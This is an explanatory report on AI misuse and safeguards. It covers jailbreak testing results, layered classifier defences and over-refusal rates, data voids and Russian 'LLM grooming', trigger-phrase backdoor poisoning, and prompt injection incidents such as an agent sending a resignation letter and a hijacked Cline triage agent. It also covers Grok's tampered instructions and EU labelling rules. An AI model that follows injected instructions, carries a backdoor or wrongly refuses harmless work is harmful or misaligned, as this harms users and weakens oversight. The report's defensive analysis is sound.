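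Some companies now test their safeguards against repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker reads the model's answers and adjusts its approach. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This test is much harder to pass, and more realistic, than one that averages over single attempts.

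### How long it takes an expert

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

Safeguards were getting harder to break, though. The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

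Progress was also very uneven. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, said in a talk that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. He also said that the latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, attributes the improvement to companies' investment in defences rather than to smarter models. In data from a public jailbreaking competition, differences in general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in robustness.

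Expert time is an imperfect measure because it counts only the work of discovering a jailbreak. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, a novice can copy it in a minute. How long it remains useful depends on how quickly the company fixes the weakness. For this reason, Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public attacks to work poorly, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead.

Evaluators kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that finds them even in the best-defended systems. That spring, its experts found one that bypassed the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with hacking. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test.

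### The same attacks on four models

Results from different tests are hard to compare, so Timm and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. They tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak building blocks and 500 combinations that experts had put together. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and hacking threats. The researchers counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

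| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), more than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks on Grok worked. Some of them used material anyone could find with about 15 minutes of searching, and other companies already use defences against every weakness in the test. A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but did no better in the other four areas.

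The zeros are less conclusive, because even if 0.3% of the random combinations worked on a model, 1,000 draws would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful. GPT-5.5 scored zero, although the UK institute's experts had already found a universal jailbreak for it. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before this test, but the result still suggests that a zero here means only that a model has no easy jailbreak.

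The differences between companies matter because a user who gets a refusal from one model can try another. Better safeguards on Claude do little to stop someone willing to use Grok. Better safeguards matter more when the best-defended model can do something the others can't.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A test's result also depends on its definition of success. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes automated attacks on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most of them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed, and a more lenient rule could have produced a higher success rate from the same answers.

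Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, someone posting under the name Pliny claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic disputed the claim, saying it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Getting a model to drop a refusal is a smaller achievement than getting dangerous instructions past a separate filter.

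The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and Anthropic said it had to cut off everyone to comply. According to the company, the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. When Anthropic restored access, it published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. A common scale would make such disputes easier to settle, though a company has an interest in how the scale rates its failures.

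### What each layer adds

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a well-documented example of layered defences. The first layer is the model's own training. To test this layer, OpenAI ran the model without any filters on prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, compared with 5.8%.

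The comparison favours Astra because the prompts targeted its predecessors' weaknesses. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, so the model's defences didn't depend only on recognising one attacker's style. Still, 8.5% of the hacking prompts got past the safeguards. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a user who made 10 attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

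The next layer is a set of classifiers, separate programs that sort content into allowed and forbidden. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or hacking. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with OpenAI's policy and can block it. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI also monitors patterns in the main model's internal activity while it writes. If those patterns suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check finishes.

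Account monitoring makes up the last layer. Besides banning users who keep trying, OpenAI can make the model more cautious with them.

Anthropic sometimes sends a request to a less capable model instead of blocking it. SecurityWeek reported at the launch that requests to Fable 5 in sensitive areas such as hacking or biology go to Claude Opus 4.8. Jailbreaking the weaker model would presumably be less useful to an attacker.

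### The price of caution

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports fewer unnecessary refusals across its general tests, so the extra caution seems to mainly affect biologists and others whose work resembles the dangerous cases.

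Security professionals have the same problem. They often need to show that a flaw is exploitable before they can decide how urgently to fix it. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. Vetting solves much of this problem for people who can get approved, but it takes time and may be harder for a student or a small firm. Anthropic made a similar choice with Fable 5, whose classifiers block some routine security testing and some requests that are merely unclear, according to SecurityBrief UK.

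Finding weaknesses before attackers do is also expensive. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100, a widely used AI chip, for 80 years. For Astra, OpenAI also hired four outside firms and told them which safeguard had blocked each attempt, information ordinary users don't get. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

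### Less protection against deception

Most of this effort doesn't extend to deceptive media. Astra's two-stage classifier system covers biology, chemistry and hacking, but not election disinformation. OpenAI's image and video tools have their own filters, which provide some protection against deepfakes, but the intensive searches for universal jailbreaks that OpenAI describes concern weapons and hacking. Timm and colleagues chose these subjects partly because companies have worked hardest on them, and infer that if safeguards fail here, they are probably weak elsewhere.

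There are sensible reasons for this priority. A biological weapon could kill far more people than a fake video is likely to, and weapons requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones. The UK institute points out that companies can block a category more freely when it has few harmless uses, and pictures of politicians, polling stations and protests have many.

But defences designed for weapons also rely on the user needing more than one successful answer. OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer slipping through, because someone developing a weapon would probably need help with many steps. Each further request is another chance to refuse, or to notice the pattern and ban the account. A forger may need only one good picture, so the relevant measure for deepfakes is the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

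Companies can strengthen safeguards on political topics when they decide to. In Schlicht's test, Gemini was the safest of the three chatbots on political claims, though not on health, and Schlicht attributes this to measures that developers took for the election. But many people who make political fakes have no safeguard to get past. The image, video and audio tools in the Brennan Center's tests produced fakes on request, and training a model to resist jailbreaks doesn't block requests that its provider allows.

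### When the user runs the model

All these defences depend on the company running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters and refusals. If the company that released it later discovers a weakness, it can't make users install a corrected version.

Recalling a model isn't realistic either. Zhang and colleagues note that Meta reported more than a billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025. Many capable models now run on ordinary consumer computers.

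Removing certain dangerous material from the training data might be a safeguard that survives a download, because the model may never learn the dangerous skill. The UK institute describes early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, though it's unclear how precisely developers can target it. The method seems better suited to specialised weapons knowledge than to political deepfakes. A model learns to draw politicians and polling stations from ordinary news pictures, and removing those would also make it useless for many legitimate purposes. Filtering out explicit images could do more against sexual deepfakes, at least until someone retrains the model on such images.

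Open release has benefits. People can use a model without sending confidential documents to an AI company, and can keep using it if the company raises its prices or shuts down. Independent researchers can examine how the model works instead of relying on the developer's description. Developers of deepfake detectors can generate as many training examples as they need. Banning open-weight models would also remove only one of several ways to get a political fake.

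The strongest argument on the other side is that a model's release can't be undone. A company that finds its hosted image tool producing fake ballots can change the tool for everyone within days, as OpenAI did with its cartoons, and can help trace the person responsible. It can do neither with a model that people have already downloaded. IISD, summarising the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

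How long closed models' safeguards can delay misuse depends on how far behind open models are. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. A year later, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap was wider for hacking, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK institute and its American counterpart also found that an earlier version, Kimi K3, trailed leading closed US models on hacking.

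The UK institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use it to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. A few months may be enough to repair important software. For deepfakes, the buffer has largely run out, because a forger can fool people without the best model. The faces that viewers in Guo and colleagues' test found hardest to identify came from a generator released in 2020.

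## How can outsiders change a model's answers and actions through the text it reads?

Outsiders can change a chatbot's answers by publishing material that it finds when it searches the web. This works best on subjects that few reliable sources cover. Outsiders can also plant material in the data a model learns from, or hide instructions in a page or email that it reads while working. Hidden instructions are most dangerous when the model is an agent that can send messages, spend money or delete files. These attackers don't need an account with the AI company, so the account bans that slow jailbreakers hardly affect them.

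### From an unknown account to a chatbot's answer

Early voting in the Texas Senate race began on October 19, 2026. The false accusation against James Talarico appeared the next day.

- October 20: An account on X posts a video of a man who says he was Talarico's student and accuses Talarico of sexual assault. More than 850,000 people see it within a day.
- October 21: NewsGuard asks chatbots about the accusation. Google's Gemini and AI Overview, and Microsoft's Copilot, repeat it. The same day, fact-checkers reach the real former student, who says the video is fake.
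- October 27: X has removed the original posts and suspended the account, but copies are still online, some with hundreds of shares.

The video mixed the lie with facts that anyone could check. Talarico had taught at the school it named, and the name of the man in the video belonged to a real former student. That former student told Lead Stories that Talarico had been a great teacher and had never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). He suspected that someone had taken pictures from his Facebook account to make the video, which he called "very bad AI".

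Researchers attribute the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for using fake whistleblowers. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. In MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), Darren Linvill of Clemson University says accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos. In 2024, the group made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

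### An accusation with no article to answer it

Gemini and Copilot almost certainly found the accusation by searching the web, because a day is far too short to retrain and release a model. Their searches would have found little besides posts about the accusation. When Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on October 21, it found no reports on the claim from established outlets.

This was a data void, a problem that researchers first described in search engines. A search engine lists the pages, so a user can see that they all come from obscure accounts, but a chatbot may turn the same pages into a confident paragraph. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Google's AI Overview also cited pages that did not mention the accusation. A reader who saw the links without opening them could easily have taken them for confirmation.

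Even then, the chatbots could have given a good answer by stating that an unknown account had made the accusation and that no established outlet had confirmed it. Microsoft had acknowledged in September that election information can be incomplete or contested, so it knew about the general problem.

NewsGuard's test doesn't show how many voters received the false answer or how often the chatbots gave it. Probably far fewer people received it than watched the video, but people who ask a chatbot about a video may be trying to check it. About 60% of Americans also report reading AI summaries of search results, though only about 10% get news from chatbots, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026).

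### Do propagandists write for chatbots?

Storm-1516 may have wanted only to fool people on X. The case that propaganda operations deliberately target chatbots rests mainly on a different operation, the Pravda network. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency, traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

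The network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and its X accounts averaged 23 followers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) concludes that the operators are writing for search engines and AI models. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI." Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

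NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no useful answer in the rest. When asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten gave reasons for the ban, which had never happened.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different result a month later. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and four of those used the links to support a falsehood.

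All 34 came from narrowly worded questions about topics that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would also have appeared in answers about famous claims. They attribute the links instead to data voids, where few other sources are available. They add that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which suggests that it isn't targeting gaps in the news.

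Their results are good evidence that the network had not corrupted chatbots' answers in general, but weaker evidence about what its operators intended, because a deliberate campaign can still mostly fail. Dougan's boast doesn't settle the matter either, since Kremlin propagandists often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Anyone can exploit the same gap on purpose. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain used a page on a personal website to publish an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating it. No reliable source on the subject existed to contradict that one page.

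### How the questions produce the answer

Much of the disagreement about Pravda comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure. NewsGuard wrote a third of its questions as if from a user who wanted to produce misinformation, and some included instructions for getting round the safeguards. A chatbot that complies with such a request has failed, but the user caused the failure, not Pravda's websites. NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim while advising caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim, and some of their questions concerned claims that reputable outlets had already debunked.

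Two tests in 2026 again produced very different results. The NPR and NewsGuard test, run in July, covered 15 recent falsehoods and included no questions from a malicious user. The six chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. In October, the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit, published a much harsher test in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It used only questions about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream outlets did not.

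| Test | What the questions covered | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda claims, with a third of questions from a malicious user | 10 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Famous and obscure Pravda claims | 4 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Recent falsehoods from three governments | 6 | About 25% failed to debunk the claim fully |
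| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids only | 2 | About 70% repeated the claim |

GDI's 70% figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28%. That is about 34% of all Mistral's answers and 20% of all Claude's. These rates are still high, and they describe the situation that matters most for a new rumour about a candidate, but they are weak evidence of a chatbot's reliability on ordinary questions.

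Chance also affects the results. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Some answers said there was no evidence for the claim, while others presented it as fact. A screenshot of one false answer therefore shows that a chatbot can make the mistake, but not how often it does.

### Filling the gap

Blocking known propaganda sites may not do much to stop a model from agreeing with false claims. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers drew on those sites, and with it only one did. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if other sites carry the same stories. NewsGuard had warned about this, noting that the Pravda network keeps adding new domains.

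Publishing something accurate may work better. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom Huo interviewed about the NPR test, found that AI tools give more false answers when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. That helps with old rumours, but it can't help people who ask about a new one before a fact-check is written.

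The company can also withhold an answer. Microsoft's Bing no longer generates AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR showed the company. Search software could withhold answers automatically when it finds only a few obscure posts about a serious accusation, or the chatbot could warn that its sources are thin. Search engines already show such warnings for some data voids, though inconsistently. Withholding answers would also mean fewer answers about genuine news in its first hours, when a true report may have only one source.

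### What 250 documents can do

A false search result stops mattering once better pages replace it, but data poisoning changes the model itself.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that the number of documents an attacker needs to poison a model barely depends on the model's size. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make bigger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

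The same 250 documents worked on the smallest model, which had learned from about 12 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and on the largest, which had learned from about 260 billion. They made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attacker had needed the same percentage for both models, the largest would have required about 5,400 documents.

The planted documents made the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in a request, and otherwise it behaved normally. An attacker could use this to disrupt a service, but not to make anyone believe a falsehood. The researchers did not show that 250 documents would be enough for much larger models, or that planting them in the original training data could produce more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Nor did they show that the gibberish would survive the safety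 training a company gives a model before release. In separate experiments, they did make models obey harmful requests by planting examples in that later training, but outsiders usually have less access to it.

A set of 250 documents can control a model, while the Pravda network's millions of articles apparently can't. The likely explanation is that the trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted the planted documents, whereas an enormous amount of accurate reporting contradicts Russia's claims about Ukraine. If that is right, poisoning a model's beliefs about a well-known subject would take far more than 250 documents, while an obscure person or company would be much more vulnerable.

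Getting material into a training set may not cost much. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large public image collections. The collections stored links instead of pictures, and the linked pages could change after someone had checked them. AI companies filter what they collect, but a filter for spam or explicit material may not reject an ordinary-looking page.

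### Instructions disguised as data

Prompt injection works by getting a model to mistake the attacker's text for an instruction, so the text doesn't have to persuade the model that something is true.

Websites once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a database command into a form, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the website's command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains that this solution isn't available for language models because they have no separate channel for commands. Developers can mark outside text and train the model to ignore orders in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

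The NCSC therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. It advises developers to assume some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. OpenAI reached a similar view that month about its web-browsing agent, comparing prompt injection to scams, which people also never fully stop.

A successful injection makes a text-only chatbot give a bad answer, which the user may notice, but an agent can act before a person can intervene. Zhang and colleagues list opening files, retrieving passwords, running code and moving money among such actions. They argue that defences designed for text-only systems don't transfer well to agents. Attackers also have a growing number of ways to reach agents. More than 10,000 public servers now offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and an attacker can hide instructions in a tool as well as in a document.

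In an example from OpenAI's own testing, an automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked an AI agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation.

### Incidents and success rates

The damage can spread well beyond the first victim. In February 2026, someone published a tampered version of Cline, a popular AI coding tool, which installed another AI agent on developers' computers without their consent. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. Cline said the intruder had used a stolen publishing key. The security researcher Adnan Khan had recently shown that a bug report containing hidden instructions could hijack the AI agent Cline used to sort such reports, potentially exposing the company's publishing keys. The intruder apparently stole the key this way. The extra agent did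 little known harm, but the intruder could have used the same access to install something much worse.

Attacks now succeed less often in tests. When Anthropic tested its browser agent in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. By November, the company reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model in a different, harder test, but still called this a meaningful risk.

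Outside tests suggest that the risk varies a lot between companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

A 0.5% success rate can be enough for an attacker. If someone sent the same malicious email to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail, about 50 agents would follow its instructions. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which ones will, and the AI company can't solve the problem by banning the accounts involved, because they belong to the victims.

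Low attack success rates in a developer's test also call for some caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

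### Limiting what an agent may do

If some injections will always succeed, the safest course is to limit what a deceived agent can do. An assistant that summarises incoming mail doesn't need permission to send any. The NCSC suggests that when a model reads an outsider's message, it should have no more privileges than the outsider would. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because an injection that can make a model send a file can also make it ignore a written rule against sending it.

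Meta published a simple version of this idea, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. In any one session, an unsupervised agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, access private information, and change things or communicate with outsiders. This blocks the usual route for stealing data, which requires all three. It doesn't prevent every kind of damage, since an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files might delete the wrong ones without access to anything private.

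Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues proposed a stricter design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model plans the task using only the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary code tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules before the system acts. If an email contains an order to send a contract to a stranger, the order can't add a step to the plan. In tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%.

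That seems a small drawback for an agent with access to a bank account. But the design works best when the user's request determines the steps in advance. If someone asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email, the agent has to take its steps from untrusted text.

Companies can also require a person's approval before an agent makes a payment or sends or deletes anything. This works well if requests are rare and clear. A person who has to approve fifty routine steps a day will probably stop reading them, and the attacker's step may look routine.

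None of these limits would have helped with the Talarico answers. Gemini and Copilot needed no special permission to repeat a false accusation, and an attacker who dictates a model's summary can mislead the reader even if the model has no tools.

### A change from inside the company

Someone who can edit a chatbot's standing instructions can change its answers directly, without planting documents or finding a data void. On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed the instructions without authorisation to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. Three months earlier, xAI had blamed an employee for an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading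 misinformation.

This kind of manipulation takes access but hardly any technical skill, and it affects every conversation at once. People noticed the May change within hours because it was so clumsy. An instruction to favour one source slightly, or to leave out one kind of criticism, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

After the incident, xAI promised that employees could no longer change the instructions without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the instructions, which later allowed Norden to check them for a rule about election disinformation. Publication makes secret changes riskier for an insider, but outsiders still have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

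Reviewers can also approve a bad change. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after an update by xAI. The company apologised and said the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours. A check for unauthorised edits would not have caught the problem, because the change came from xAI itself.

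## What do labelling laws require, and whom do they miss?

Labelling laws mainly bind the companies that make AI tools and the people who use those tools for work. In the European Union, a private individual can post a deepfake on social media without labelling it, and the AI Act doesn't require the platform to label it either. A professional propagandist abroad must label a deepfake aimed at Europeans, but can ignore the rule fairly safely by staying anonymous.

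### The tool marks, the publisher labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides transparency duties between providers, which develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, which use one professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what each must do. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will presumably follow them.

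A provider must ensure that the images, video, audio and text its system generates carry a mark that software can read. It must also give people a way to check for the mark, so marking alone would not be enough for the companies that Indicator found had no dedicated detector. The marks should withstand ordinary editing and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible, which is a sensible limit because no watermark can survive every attack. Source code, very short outputs and routine editing are exempt.

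This duty does not require a visible mark, so Google could make the logo on its AI pictures optional in August and still comply, provided its hidden marks were good enough.

Anyone who makes a deepfake professionally (the "deployer") must label it in a way that people can see or hear without special software, no later than when they first encounter it. A notice in the terms of use doesn't count, and neither does the provider's hidden watermark. If viewers are likely to join a video halfway through, a label at the start isn't enough by itself.

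The Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly. The person or event shown doesn't have to be real, as long as it plausibly could be, and the maker doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. A photorealistic picture of an invented voter stuffing a ballot box would probably need a label. The cartoons that ChatGPT now draws of such scenes probably wouldn't, since the Commission lists a cartoon of a historical event among its examples of what isn't a deepfake.

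Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the courts. One of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated summary of a town council decision, published on a newspaper's website. The rule doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, because nobody has published it. The chatbot's provider must tell the user that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must put a machine-readable mark in the text. Neither the notice nor the mark would have shown a European voter that Gemini's answer about James Talarico was false.

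### Satire, art and the checked article

A deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still be labelled, but the deployer may do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film, for instance, might carry the label in its opening titles.

The Commission interprets "evidently" to exclude anything whose nature might be unclear to its audience, and a work that is both informative and creative must carry the ordinary label. The Kentucky advertisement that showed Thomas Massie in a "throuple" would probably have qualified for the lighter rule if a European campaign had made it. The lifelike videos of Talarico making embarrassing declarations are a harder case, because a viewer who didn't know the candidate's views could take them literally.

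Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must include checking the facts, not just the spelling. The exemption no longer applies if the publisher lets an AI make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The publisher must also make public who is responsible and how to contact them.

The exemption for text that an editor has reviewed spares newspapers from labelling every article that an AI tool helped to write. However, readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article had a careful editor or its publisher broke the rule.

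### Dates, fines and enforcers

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, and deployers have had to label new deepfakes since then. The only delay was for providers of generative systems that were already on the market, who had until December 2 to start marking their output. An EU ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect that same day (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

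Deepfakes made before August 2 don't need labels. Text made before that date needs a label if it is published afterwards, but the Commission's guidelines contain no such rule for deepfakes. Read literally, they would let a campaign make a deepfake video in July and post it months later without a label.

A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

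National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of other products, do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office oversees only systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. These include many of the best-known chatbots and image generators. Anyone can file a complaint.

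It is too early to judge how well this will work. The marking duty had applied to older systems for three days by December 5, so tests of those systems from the autumn can't show that a provider violated it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires marks that work but doesn't specify a technology. A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published in June 2026, commits providers that sign it to using both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. The Code doesn't name C2PA's provenance records, but the IPTC says they are the only existing technology that fits its description of the metadata.

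Signatories must also let the public check for their marks free of charge, and by February 2, 2027 their detectors must work together. Signatories can either adopt a shared standard that sends each query to the right detector or add a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use. Either option would mean fact-checkers no longer have to guess which detector to use, as they did for most of 2026.

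Under another measure, a signatory agrees to keep any metadata marks it can recognise when a user uploads AI content for further editing, and to forbid users from deliberately removing them. If someone uses Gemini to finish a picture started in Runway, as the Brennan Center's researchers did, Google should try to preserve any recognisable mark that Runway attached.

Deployers that sign the code agree to place labels where people will notice them. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), the label should normally be part of the content itself, which would help it survive a screenshot. The EU also offers an optional common icon in three versions.

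The European Commission has accepted the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories are keeping to it. Companies can legally decline to sign, but they must then show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that they may get more requests for information.

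### Who had signed by November

On November 18, the European Commission's list (2026) contained 266 organisations, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars.

xAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, Runway, Stability AI and Adobe were not on the list. They include some of the best-known makers of synthetic images, video and voices.

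A missing signature is poor evidence that a company doesn't mark its content. Adobe helps lead the C2PA effort, and Google lists ElevenLabs as a SynthID partner. If these companies offer their tools in the EU, they have the same legal duties as the signatories, but outsiders have less information about how they plan to comply.

The deployers' section had 219 signatories, including advertising agencies, consultancies, news sites, Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. Few seem likely to publish a deceptive video of a candidate.

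The Code has also had some effect outside Europe. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, reports that Anthropic started putting an invisible watermark in text from Claude models released after August 2, and did so worldwide.

### One fake, from the tool to the feed

Suppose someone uses a commercial video generator to make a realistic clip of a European candidate taking a bribe. An anonymous account outside the EU posts it without a label, and a large platform shows it to people in the candidate's country.

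A company that offers an AI generator in the EU must mark the clips the tool produces, wherever the company is based. Marking is the easiest step to enforce because the company is identifiable and has customers and revenue.

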